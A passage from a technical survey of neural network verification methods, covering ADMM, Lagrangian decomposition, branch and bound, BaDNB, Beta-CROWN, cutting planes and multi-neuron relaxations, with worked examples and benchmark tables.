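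ADMM treats each linear step and each activation step as a separate layer φₖ. A shared vector sₖ stands for the values between two layers. Each layer also has its own copies of its input and output, yₖ and tₖ, which should satisfy

yₖ = sₖ and tₖ = sₖ₊₁.

Each pair (yₖ, tₖ) must lie in a convex set Cₖ. For a linear layer, this set contains all pairs with t = Wy + b. For a ReLU layer, it contains all pairs in which each neuron's input and output lie in that neuron's triangle.

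Let eₖ and fₖ be running totals of the past disagreements in the two equations. They are the multipliers, up to a sign and a scale factor. A round has three updates:

- Each layer projects (sₖ − eₖ, sₖ₊₁ − fₖ) onto Cₖ, which gives new copies yₖ and tₖ.
- Each shared vector becomes the average of yₖ + eₖ and tₖ₋₁ + fₖ₋₁.
- The totals grow by the remaining disagreements, yₖ − sₖ and tₖ − sₖ₊₁.

The input and output are exceptions. The input s₀ is the projection of y₀ + e₀ onto S. The output has only one copy, which the program shifts by c/ρ to increase the objective, where ρ is the penalty weight.

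Projecting a point onto a set means finding the point of the set closest to it. For an ambiguous ReLU, the program projects a point in the plane onto the triangle. A point inside the triangle stays where it is. For any other point, the program finds the nearest point on each of the three sides and keeps the closest. In the small network, the upper side is x = z/2 + 1, and the point (1, 2) moves to (1.2, 1.6).

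For a linear layer, write y° and t° for the values to project. The program has to minimise ‖y − y°‖² + ‖Wy + b − t°‖², which leads to the equations

(I + WᵀW)y = y° + Wᵀ(t° − b).

The matrix on the left depends only on the weights, so a program can factor it once and reuse the factors in every round, for every image and every rule. In the small network, WᵀW is twice the identity, so the matrix is 3I and solving the equations means dividing by 3. If the input values are (0, 0) and the pre-activation values are (2, 2), the projection gives a = 4/3 and b = 0, with both pre-activations at 4/3. This value of a is outside the box, and the projection of s₀ onto S corrects it.

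Factoring the matrix is the main extra work compared with the proximal solver. For a dense layer with n inputs, it takes on the order of n³ operations, and each later solve takes about n². If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the program can factor the smaller matrix I + WWᵀ instead.

ADMM converges for every positive ρ if the sets are convex and closed and the relaxed problem has an optimal solution with finite multipliers. ReLU networks with box inputs meet these conditions, because the relaxation is a linear program with a solution. With curved units, proving that finite multipliers exist takes a separate argument, such as the one by Salman and colleagues. If the program used the ReLU's graph instead of the triangle, the set would not be convex and the usual convergence proof would not apply.

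The proof also relies on having only two sets of variables to update in turn. Once the shared vectors are fixed, each layer's projection can be computed independently, and once the copies are fixed, so can each average. A method that updates three or more coupled sets once each before changing the multipliers can diverge even on a convex problem, so ADMM's guarantee may not hold for the proximal solver when it is run with a single pass.

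After T rounds, the standard worst-case error bound is proportional to 1/T for ADMM and 1/√T for the subgradient method. The ADMM bound applies to averages over the rounds. The choice of ρ doesn't affect whether ADMM converges, but a poor choice can make it converge very slowly.

Unlike the dual methods, ADMM doesn't give a guaranteed bound if it stops early. Until the copies agree, its output value may be above or below the relaxation's optimum. For example, if all variables start at 0, the first output value for the small network is 0, although the true maximum is 2. Converting the running totals for the pre-activations into multipliers μ and computing D(μ) gives a valid bound even if the totals are inaccurate, though it may be loose. The quality of these multipliers therefore matters more for a proof than the accuracy of ADMM's solution.

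### Cutting the network at one layer

All these methods use multipliers to keep some connection between neighbouring layers. A cruder alternative is to cut the network at one layer, compute bounds on the pre-activations there, and treat the resulting box as the input set for the remaining layers. Verifying those layers is then a smaller problem.

The cut is a special case of Lagrangian decomposition, with everything before the cut in one group, everything after it in another, and the multipliers between them set to 0. The first group then affects the bound only through the limits. On the small network, cutting before the ReLUs gives the interval bound of 4 again, even with an exact solver for the second group.

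The result depends strongly on how the verifier computes the box. In the deeper example with z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 2.5, if the verifier cuts the network just before the third ReLU and computes the box with interval arithmetic, it gets an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. Solving the first part exactly gives an upper bound of −0.5 on z₃, which proves that the output is always 0. With exact bounds, this cut loses no information needed to bound the output, because only one number crosses it. If several numbers cross a cut, even exact bounds on each one ignore the dependence between them.

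Splitting the network makes sense when a solver can only handle small problems. One such solver is an Ising machine, which is hardware that searches for the minimum of a quadratic function of two-valued variables. One of these variables can represent a ReLU's on-off state, but each continuous number needs several, so even a modest network can be too large for the machine.

An Ising machine is usually a heuristic solver. It returns a good candidate without proving that no better one exists, so, like an attack, it gives no upper bound. The candidate may also not be a real counterexample, because the box can contain values that no input produces. To confirm a counterexample, the verifier has to find an input that produces the candidate's values at the cut, or at least one that breaks the rule.

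### Giving the linear program to a general solver

For ReLU networks with box inputs, the single-neuron relaxation is a linear program, so a general solver can solve it without splitting it. Traditional solvers use the simplex method or interior-point methods, which run mainly on a CPU. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* notes that most approaches based on linear programs return a valid bound only after solving the problem to optimality. The dual simplex method can give valid bounds earlier, but each iteration takes a lot of computation.

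Several newer solvers run on GPUs and use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method. Suppose the program is to maximise qᵀw subject to Aw = r, with each entry of w between its lower and upper limits. The vector w contains all the network's variables, plus extra ones that turn inequalities into equations. With multipliers y, one round is

w⁺ = the point w + τ(q − Aᵀy), with each entry clipped to its limits,

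y⁺ = y + σ(A(2w⁺ − w) − r).

The term 2w⁺ − w extrapolates w's latest step, which prevents the oscillations of a simpler alternating update. The method converges if the program has a solution and τσ times the square of A's largest singular value is less than 1. Each round needs only one multiplication by A and one by its transpose, without factoring a matrix.

A general solver stops when the constraints hold up to some tolerance, and its objective value may then be slightly too low. If every variable has finite limits, the multipliers give a safe bound again:

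rᵀy + the maximum of (q − Aᵀy)ᵀw over the limits.

This is weak duality for the whole linear program. The verifier can instead take only the multipliers on the linear layers' equations and compute D(μ). This handles the triangles exactly, and the resulting bound can't be looser than the first if both use the same limits.

General solvers have to store the network as a matrix A, which is wasteful for convolutions. The 2020 paper's CIFAR-10 network starts with a convolution of 16 filters, each covering 4 × 4 pixels in three colour channels, so this layer has only 768 weights. For a 32 × 32 image with a one-pixel border added, and with the filters moving two pixels at a time, the layer's matrix has nearly 200,000 non-zero entries. The specialised methods avoid this matrix by applying the filters directly.

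A general solver accepts any additional linear constraint without a new derivation. For example, Ehlers's constraint that the rule must be broken involves several neurons at once. Including it in the linear program adds one row to A, while the decomposition would need another multiplier and changes to the affected neuron problems.

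## How well does the method work on real networks, and is it still used?

Dvijotham and colleagues tested their method mainly on networks with sigmoid and tanh units, because most verifiers of the time accepted only piecewise linear units. For ReLU networks, they had already proved that the best dual bound equals the optimum of Ehlers's linear program, so a test would have shown little new about tightness.

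### Image classifiers in 2018

They measured the adversarial error rate, which is the robust error in Salman and colleagues' later experiments. The true rate lies between the share of images on which an attack succeeds and the share that a verifier can't certify. The verifier's share depends only on the sign of each bound. On the small network, a bound of 3 certifies the 3.5 rule just as well as the true maximum of 2 would, so the two shares can agree even when the bounds are loose.

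Verification was limited to 300 seconds for each pair of an image and a rival label, or up to 45 minutes per image with nine rival labels. The competing verifier, a semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, needs only one run per pair of labels, so Dvijotham and colleagues spread its running time over the test images.

For changes of up to about 2 pixel units (2 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255), the verified error rate nearly matched the error rate under the attack. The semidefinite method gave useful bounds only for the smallest model, which had 20 hidden units. However, that method applies only to networks with one hidden layer, and the plots show it as failing on all the deeper ones, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks.

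A second set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 models was trained on attacked images. Dvijotham and colleagues believed their bounds were the first non-trivial ones for CIFAR-10, though they acknowledged that the model was rather poor. They also acknowledged that Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, had stronger results for larger changes of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 26 pixel units, or 13 times the range where the dual bound was nearly tight.

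The difference comes largely from training. The other two groups trained their networks to make their own bounds small, while the dual method was applied to networks without changing how they were trained. This is useful for verifying an existing network, but someone who can still retrain the network will probably gain more from doing so than from using a better verifier. Salman and colleagues' later measurements at the same radius support this.

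### Switching predictions and sums of digits

Two further tests used the dual bound as part of a larger calculation. In the first, a network predicts whether a software repository on GitHub will reach more than 40 commits within 250 days. It updates its prediction as the days pass, using features such as the time left and the progress so far. Dvijotham and colleagues trained it on data from 10,000 repositories and asked how often an attacker could switch the prediction by changing the features up to 3% at each step.

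The verifier first finds the predictions it can't rule out for each day. A dynamic program then picks one of these per day to maximize the number of switches. If both answers are possible on Monday, only "yes" on Tuesday and both again on Wednesday, the worst sequence is no, yes, no, with two switches. No real attack can exceed this number, because it can only produce predictions that the verifier failed to exclude. The number may be too high, though, since an attack may not be able to produce some of those predictions. Across 100 repositories that the network had not seen, the early predictions were the easiest to attack, as one would expect when the network has little information.

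The second test concerns how far the sum of two predicted handwritten digits can move from the true sum when an attacker divides a single budget between the two images. The paper doesn't describe the encoding in detail, but one way is to certify, for each image and each wrong digit, a budget below which the network can't output that digit. Suppose the true digits are 3 and 5, and the verifier proves that turning the 3 into a 9 takes at least 4 units and turning the 5 into a 9 takes at least 3. An answer of 18 requires two nines, which take at least 7 units together, so a total budget of 6 rules it out.

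The bounds for a network with two hidden sigmoid layers came close to the best attack's result. But the published plot covers only one randomly chosen pair of images, so it is stronger evidence that the method can express such a rule than that the resulting bounds are usually tight.

### Comparing solvers with the same time budget

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* and the extended version by De Palma and colleagues moved the comparison to ReLU networks. Both papers use a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained on images attacked with changes of up to 8/255, and compute bounds for changes of up to 12/255. They use the commercial solver Gurobi to find the exact optimum of the single-neuron relaxation, then measure how far above it the other methods' bounds are.

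One iteration of the proximal solver takes longer than one subgradient step, so to be fair, the papers compare the solvers using iteration counts that take the same average time. In the branch-and-bound experiments described below, the proximal solver runs for 100 iterations, the subgradient method on the decomposition for 160, and the subgradient method on the original dual for 260.

In both papers, the proximal solver gave the best bounds on average, followed by the subgradient method on the decomposition and then the original 2018 dual. Both subgradient methods used Adam with the same settings, so the difference between their bounds comes from the formulation. Converting the original dual's final multipliers, by keeping μ and recomputing λ, recovered only part of that difference, so it helps to optimize the better dual from the start.

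De Palma and colleagues also ran CROWN, which needs one backward pass. The iterative solvers took about a thousand times as long but gave clearly tighter bounds. Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much looser and saved hardly any time, because a single iteration of its simplex method takes a long time on a problem of this size.

These experiments compute an upper limit on the margin by which the true label wins. A negative limit proves that the network is vulnerable, because it means that every image in the set gets a wrong label, but people rarely need to know that. Proving robustness requires a lower limit on the margin. The two problems have the same form, so the solvers would probably rank the same way on both, but the tests don't show how many images each solver would certify.

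Neither paper includes ADMM, the method behind *DeepSplit*, among its solvers. ADMM has a better worst-case rate of convergence, but that doesn't show how it would have ranked in these comparisons.

### Branch and bound

No solver can go below the best dual bound, which may be too high to prove a rule that holds. When the bound on the violation is positive and no counterexample has been found, branch and bound splits the problem into two cases that together cover every input. It bounds each case, drops those with a bound of zero or less, and splits the others again. It stops when no cases are left, which proves the rule, or when it finds an input that breaks the rule.

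In a ReLU network, the natural split is to take one ambiguous neuron and treat z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases. In each case, the neuron's triangle shrinks to a straight line. Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the relaxation is exact, so the procedure must end, though it may take 2ⁿ cases.

This suits the Lagrangian split well, because fixing a neuron's sign only changes its interval from [l, u] to [l, 0] or [0, u]. The parent's multipliers remain valid for both children and give a bound at least as good as before, since tightening the limits never makes the bound worse. Hundreds of cases differ only in their lists of limits, so a GPU can bound them all together with the same weight matrices.

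On the small network, the best bound before any split is 3, and the 2.5 rule is out of reach. Splitting on z₁ gives one case that is settled and one that is not:

| Case | μ₁ | μ₂ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Input | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | −½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | −1 | −½ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

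In the second case, the relaxation still allows a = b = 1, where z₂ is 0 and its triangle is highest. The larger of the two bounds is therefore 3, so the first split has not improved the overall bound. Splitting the second case on z₂ lowers the bound to 2 in both parts. The three remaining cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 2, which proves the 2.5 rule.

### Many loose bounds or a few tight ones

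BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier, used Gurobi to solve a linear program for every case. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* replaced Gurobi with the dual solvers and kept the rest. The test set contains three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 ReLUs. These are the average times, with the share of rules left unsettled after an hour in brackets:

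| Method for bounding | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s (10.6%) | 2,912 s (50.7%) | 3,007 s (54.0%) |
| Original dual, subgradient | 427 s (6.5%) | 1,049 s (20.0%) | 509 s (9.6%) |
| Decomposition, subgradient | 377 s (5.8%) | 920 s (18.0%) | 390 s (7.2%) |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 s (5.8%) | 891 s (18.0%) | 385 s (6.8%) |

Most of the speedup comes between the first two rows. The 2018 dual makes verification about three to six times as fast, and the best decomposition solver then cuts the remaining time by 14 to 24%. Part of the first speedup comes from hardware, because Gurobi ran on one processor core and the dual solvers ran on a GPU. The paper defends this comparison by arguing that one of the method's main advantages is that it is easy to run in parallel. That seems fair, but it means the figures compare whole systems and not just algorithms.

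De Palma and colleagues repeated the test with Gurobi on six cores and 100 rules for each network. The proximal solver was still ahead, by a factor of 1.7 on Base and 3.8 on Deep. They also tried the opposite extreme and bounded each case only with CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, taking the better of the two. On the Deep network, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Method for bounding | Cases per rule | Average time | Unsettled |
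|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 848 | 783 s | 7% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 18,140 | 207 s | 3% |
| Backward passes only | 382,353 | 2,055 s | 53% |

The average time per case is about 0.9 seconds for Gurobi, 0.011 for the proximal solver and 0.005 for the backward passes. The last two are surprisingly close, given that the solvers themselves differ in speed by a factor of around a thousand. A likely reason is that the verifier spends much of its time recomputing the intermediate bounds for every case, whichever method it uses for the output. If so, looser bounds save little time per case and create many more cases.

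De Palma and colleagues say the backward passes also do so badly because each one starts from scratch. The dual solvers start each case from its parent's multipliers and improve on them, so each case builds on the work done higher in the tree.

The people who built the test set used binary search to choose the size of the allowed changes, so that each rule was neither trivial nor hopeless for BaBSR. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing verifiers, but they don't show how often verification succeeds on ordinary images.

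### BaDNB

De Palma and colleagues built the verifier BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) around the proximal solver. It handles 100 to 1,600 cases at once, depending on the experiment. It changes the bounding and three other parts of BaBSR.

Ideally, a verifier would choose which neuron to split by trying every possible split, bounding both children and keeping the split that helps most, but with thousands of neurons this takes far too long. BaBSR instead estimates the effect of every split from one backward pass, and gives a high score to splits that greatly improve either child's bound. De Palma and colleagues score each split by the child that improves less, because a split that settles one child and leaves the other as hard as before has gained little. They use these scores only to choose at most two candidates per layer. They then bound both children of each candidate with CROWN and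 Wong and Kolter's method, and choose the split whose worse child has the best bound. They call this filtered smart branching.

In the small network, looking only one step ahead is misleading. Splitting on either neuron leaves the worse child with a bound of 3, so by this measure no split appears to help, even though two splits in a row solve the problem.

The second change is that BaDNB computes the intermediate bounds only once, before the first split, using the tighter of CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method for each layer. BaBSR recomputes them after every split, because a split in an early layer can tighten the bounds in all later layers. In the largest batches, this meant computing up to 45,000 bounds at once.

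The third change is that BaDNB adjusts the number of solver iterations. Near the top of the tree, splitting improves the bounds quickly, so a rough bound is enough. Further down, each split improves them less. BaDNB keeps a running average of the improvement from splitting and increases the number of iterations when doing so appears to offer a greater improvement for the extra time.

The effect of these changes on the average time, in seconds, is:

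| Version | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal bounds, BaBSR's choice of splits | 823 | 524 | 234 |
| New score alone | 704 | 300 | 256 |
| Splits chosen by a trained network | 634 | 275 | 88 |
| Filtered smart branching | 546 | 247 | 32 |
| The same, with CROWN's limits updated at each split | 385 | 248 | 18 |
| The same, with CROWN's limits computed once | 329 | 230 | 11 |
| Full BaDNB | 309 | 166 | 10.5 |

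(The first four versions also compute a second bound for each case, which slows them down slightly.)

On the Deep network, the choice of splits matters most. Filtered smart branching cuts the average number of cases from 15,443 to 1,702. It needs no training, yet it outperforms Lu and Kumar's approach, which uses a trained graph neural network to choose the splits. On the Wide network, computing the intermediate bounds only once nearly triples the number of cases, from 15,750 to 43,953, but still saves a little time. This fits the suspicion that computing those bounds took much of the time.

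The paper's text slightly overstates two of its results. It claims that updating CROWN's limits at each split saves time on all three networks, but on Wide the average rises from 246 to 248 seconds. It also claims that the adjustable iterations cut the time on Wide by 40%, but the fall from 230 to 166 seconds is 28%.

### Where the factor of 50 comes from

The abstract reports speed-ups of "factors up to 50" over earlier complete verifiers. The closest result is on the Deep network, where BaDNB took 10.5 seconds on average and ERAN, a verifier that combines several kinds of bounds with exact solvers, took 546. BaDNB was 3.8 times as fast as ERAN on Wide and 2.6 times as fast on Base, though ERAN left fewer rules unsettled on Base, 5% against 7%. ERAN's times come from the 2020 edition of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, where it ran on 14 processor cores, while BaDNB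 ran on a GPU.

De Palma and colleagues also tested two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, both trained for robustness with a method called COLT. The rules required robustness against every wrong label, for changes of 2/255 and 8/255. BaDNB failed to settle 4 of 82 rules on the first network and 8 of 56 on the second, while BaBSR with proximal bounds failed to settle 18 and 19. On these networks too, the design of the search mattered as much as the solver.

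VeriNet, one of the best performers on these networks in the competition, left 19 rules open on each, but it had only five minutes per rule while BaDNB had an hour. The reported average times count every rule that VeriNet didn't finish in five minutes as a full hour, which makes the averages hard to compare. BaDNB's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### The same splits in bound propagation

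BaDNB's experiments seemed to show that backward passes alone are too weak for branch and bound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that much of this weakness had a specific, fixable cause.

When a split fixes a ReLU as on or off, bound propagation replaces its two bounding lines with the exact one, x = z if on or x = 0 if off. But the backward pass doesn't enforce the corresponding sign of z, so the final step still maximises over the whole input set, including inputs that belong to the other case.

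On the small network, this can make a split harmful. The rule that the output is at least *a* is true, and bound propagation proves it without any split if the lower lines have slope ½. Suppose the verifier splits on both neurons anyway. When both are off, the output is 0 and the violation is *a*. The conditions for both being off, a + b ≤ 0 and a − b ≤ 0, imply that *a* is at most 0, but bound propagation does not use them and gives a maximum of 1. No ambiguous neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot prove the rule.

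Wang and colleagues add a multiplier β ≥ 0 for every split. In a maximisation, a neuron fixed as on contributes an extra βz, and a neuron fixed as off contributes −βz. Both terms are at least 0 for every input that belongs to the case, so the bound stays valid for any β ≥ 0. In the example, β = ½ for both neurons gives

a − ½(a + b) − ½(a − b) = 0,

which settles the case.

The program passes these terms backwards together with the lines and improves α and β with a few gradient steps. Wang and colleagues show that when the intermediate bounds are fixed, the resulting problem is equivalent to the linear program with the split conditions included. The program can also adjust the intermediate bounds during the search and then do better than the usual linear program, which keeps them fixed.

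The new multipliers also help the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose a third neuron computes *a* − 0.1, and the verifier fixes it as on while the other two are off. These conditions contradict each other because they require *a* to be both at least 0.1 and at most 0. Raising all three multipliers together, with the third twice as large as each of the others, lowers the bound without limit, so the verifier can drop the case. Plain bound propagation often can't detect such contradictions, and a verifier built on it is incomplete unless it runs a slower check.

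The original dual never had this problem. If a neuron is fixed as on, its interval is [0, u] and its subproblem is to maximise (μ − λ)z. The maximum is 0 for every μ up to λ, and the difference λ − μ plays the role of β. If a neuron is fixed as off, its interval is [l, 0], the maximum is 0 for every μ ≥ 0, and μ plays the role of β. Bound propagation removed this freedom by always setting μ to λ or 0. Beta-CROWN restores it only for the neurons that have been split, so the search has one α for each ambiguous ReLU and one β for each split.

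Wang and colleagues report that their verifier is up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs on the CIFAR-10 networks above. They also report that it is faster and leaves fewer rules unsettled than other GPU-based verifiers, including that of De Palma and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' verifier can choose its splits with filtered smart branching, which comes from BaDNB. It also works as an incomplete verifier if stopped early, because the largest bound among the cases still open is valid for the whole problem.

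### The position in 2026

The verifier built on this method, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2021 with the highest total score. Its way of computing bounds still influences research in 2026. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* and the verification study on joint source-channel coding both use or describe optimised slopes, and the tutorial on control explains how to use α,β-CROWN. Kern and colleagues compare their SLiR method with α-CROWN. These papers are only a sample and don't show what engineers run in practice, but none of them searches over separate multipliers μ and λ for every layer.

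Optimised slopes have the advantage of needing fewer variables and allowing the same search to update the intermediate bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues had wanted to avoid losing convexity, but its loss does not seem to have been a serious obstacle in practice.

Recent verifiers handle more types of unit, including GELU, Mish and sine, but the size of the networks they can verify has grown less clearly. On Kern and colleagues' sigmoid network of 3,000 neurons, neither SLiR nor α-CROWN could verify more than a third of the images. That network is much smaller than the ReLU network with 49,411 units from 2021. The two results are not directly comparable, because the networks were trained differently and tested under different rules, and BaDNB could split its cases while SLiR and α-CROWN computed a single bound.

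The layer-by-layer dual still appears occasionally. Tao and colleagues present it as an example, and Fukuda and colleagues use a dual of this kind to choose the splits in their verifier for pairs of runs, but they compute the bounds with a linear program.

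## What can be added when treating each neuron alone is too loose?

In the small network, no multipliers μ and λ give a bound below 3, although the true maximum is 2. Branch and bound can improve on this. A verifier can also tighten the relaxation itself, either with constraints that tie several variables together or with a more flexible kind of multiplier. Tightening the relaxation usually makes the calculation larger or harder, and sometimes the calculation no longer splits into small problems.

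### A constraint on two neurons

For every allowed input of the small network, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The verifier uses this fact by adding β(2 − x₁ − x₂) to the Lagrangian, where β ≥ 0 is a multiplier. The bound stays valid for any such β because 2 − x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 in every real run of the network. The sign conditions in Beta-CROWN work similarly.

The two neurons still have separate problems. The new term only changes the coefficient of each activation from 1 to 1 − β and adds a constant 2β. With the best μ for each β, the totals are:

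| β | Neurons and input | Constant | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1½ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A multiplier of ½ is enough to prove the 2.5 rule, and a multiplier of 1 gives the true maximum.

The example is circular, of course, since anyone who knows that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 has already solved the problem. In practice a joint constraint has to be easier to prove than the rule, or help with many rules. Checking the four cases of the small network also proves that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + a, or, in terms of the pre-activations,

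x₁ + x₂ − ½(z₁ + z₂) ≤ 1.

The triangles allow this expression to reach 2. The new constraint implies both that the output is at most 2 and that it never exceeds *a* by more than 1. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 doesn't help prove the second bound, because at a = b = 0 the triangles still allow both activations to be 1.

A single false joint constraint can make the bound false, so a certificate has to include a proof of every joint constraint it uses.

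### Cutting planes from an integer-programming solver

Optimisers call such a constraint a cutting plane, or cut, because it cuts off part of the relaxation without removing any real run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extend bound propagation to arbitrary linear cuts. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each ambiguous ReLU a switch s, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A cut has the form

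Σ (hⱼzⱼ + gⱼxⱼ + qⱼsⱼ) ≤ d,

and the sum can include neurons from any layer. The switches are there because many standard cuts from integer programming need them.

Even a cut that links the first layer to the last leaves the neurons separate, because each of its terms contains only one neuron's variables. Once β is fixed, the cut just shifts the coefficients of z, x and s. The problem for an ambiguous neuron becomes

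maximise μz − λx − κs,

where κ is the sum of βq over all cuts, and μ and λ include the shifts from the cuts. The maximum is

max(μl, 0, −κ, (μ − λ)u − κ).

The first two values apply when the unit is off, and the other two when it is on. With κ = 0, this is the original ReLU formula. In a backward pass with negative λ, the slope multiplier becomes μ = (λu + κ)/(u − l), kept between λ and 0, so a cut can change the slope of a neuron's upper line. The program improves β and the lower slopes α together by gradient steps. Beta-CROWN's sign conditions are the special case where each cut contains a single pre-activation.

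Zhang and colleagues leave the search for cuts to an off-the-shelf mixed-integer solver. The solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, so it may get a solution with s = ½. It then derives a cut, which is an inequality that holds whenever every switch is 0 or 1 but fails at this solution. The researchers turn off the solver's own branching and run it on the CPU while the GPU carries out branch and bound. A cut that holds for the whole problem also holds in every case that branching creates, so thousands of cases can share it.

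The idea came from the observation that on some hard rules, the leading verifiers ran out of time while a mixed-integer solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. With cuts, GCP-CROWN became the first verifier to settle every rule in the oval20 benchmark, which uses the Base, Wide and Deep CIFAR-10 networks, taking less than 5 seconds per rule on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many rules as the best tool of VNN-COMP 2021. GCP-CROWN is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition again in 2022.

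In GCP-CROWN, changing β requires a new backward pass. Zhou and colleagues avoid this in their solver for general optimisation problems by propagating every constraint back to a linear inequality in the inputs before attaching multipliers. Trying new multipliers then requires only a weighted sum. Suppose we want to maximise x on [0, 1] subject to x ≤ ½. The objective alone gives a bound of 1 on every box that contains 1, however often the solver splits. With a multiplier of 1, the Lagrangian is x + (½ − x), which equals ½ everywhere, so the bound is ½ on every box. The same inequalities can also show that a box contains no solution, if some non-negative combination of them fails on the whole box.

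### Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons

A verifier can also build joint constraints without a mixed-integer solver, but doing so for every group of neurons takes too long. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore pick only two or three ambiguous neurons from one layer at a time. They score neurons by adapting a rule for choosing which neuron to split, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting is one whose own relaxation is too loose.

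The left-hand sides of the constraints are sums and differences of the terms x − mz, where m is the slope of a neuron's upper or lower line. For d neurons, there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations of signs that involve at least two neurons, or 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To find a valid right-hand side, the program computes a dual bound on the left-hand side for each combination of neurons being on or off, and keeps the largest bound.

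In the small network the upper lines have slope ½, so one left-hand side is x₁ + x₂ − ½(z₁ + z₂). It equals *a* if both units are on, *b* if only the first is on, −*b* if only the second is on, and −*a* if neither is on. All four values are at most 1, which gives the constraint from the previous example.

Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the limits on the neurons. Shmuel and Katz do all this only before the first split and go back to DeepPoly afterwards, since repeating it would take too long. They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex, and compared it with ordinary Marabou and with a version that builds joint constraints for nearly all ambiguous neurons. These are the numbers of rules each version settled within 235 minutes:

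| Network | Rules | Ordinary | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Two thirds of the improvement over ordinary Marabou comes from one network, which has eight layers of 100 neurons. The last four networks were each tested on only one MNIST image, so their results may not carry over to other images. In the fifth row, joint constraints on nearly all neurons settled every rule but took an average of 6,485 seconds per rule. The selective version averaged 54 seconds on the rules it settled.

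### One neuron with all its inputs

A verifier can also keep the neurons separate but relax each ReLU together with its weighted sum, as Anderson and colleagues do. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives the same convex hull of the combined function without the binary variables that mark each ReLU as on or off.

Let the neuron's inputs be yᵢ, each between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, with z = wᵀy + b. Suppose the weights are positive (for a negative weight, swap that input's limits). For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and the others at their upper limits. For each set I with ℓ(I) ≥ 0, and each further input k that would make ℓ negative if it joined I, there is an inequality

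x ≤ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)(yₖ − Lₖ)/(Uₖ − Lₖ),

where the sum runs over I. In the small network this gives x₁ ≤ 1 + a and x₁ ≤ 1 + b for the first neuron, and x₂ ≤ 1 + a and x₂ ≤ 1 − b for the second. The two inequalities with b are the pair that gave the exact bound of 2 earlier.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, but given a solution of the relaxation, a program can quickly find the one it violates most. The program sorts the inputs by how far each lies between its limits, from low to high, and adds them to I as long as ℓ(I) stays non-negative. The first input that would make ℓ(I) negative becomes k. At the relaxed optimum of the small network, a = 1, b = 0 and x₁ = 1.5. Input b is halfway between its limits and input a is at its upper limit, so b enters I and a becomes k. The resulting inequality is x₁ ≤ 1 + b, which limits x₁ to 1 when b = 0 and so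 rules out this solution.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* adds such inequalities to a linear program. It also uses them in bound propagation, where one violated inequality replaces a neuron's upper line before a second backward pass. Out of the first 1,000 MNIST images, the methods verified these numbers, with the average time per image in brackets:

| Method | 6 layers of 100 | 9 layers of 200 | Large convolutional |
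|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| DeepPoly with new upper lines | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| Linear program, triangles only | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| Linear program with new inequalities | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) |
| Images that resisted the attack | 842 | 911 | 831 |

On six of the seven networks tested, propagation with the new lines verified more images than the exact solution of the triangle relaxation, and took much less time. A fast method can therefore exceed the limit that Salman and colleagues measured. But on the first two networks in the table, a large share of the images on which the attack failed remained unverified.

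### An active set of multipliers

Pricing these inequalities in a dual method seems hopeless at first, because every one of them needs its own multiplier. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, keep nearly all of the multipliers at 0. They use Anderson and colleagues' version with a switch,

x ≤ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − (1 − s)Lᵢ) + s(b + Σ wᵢUᵢ),

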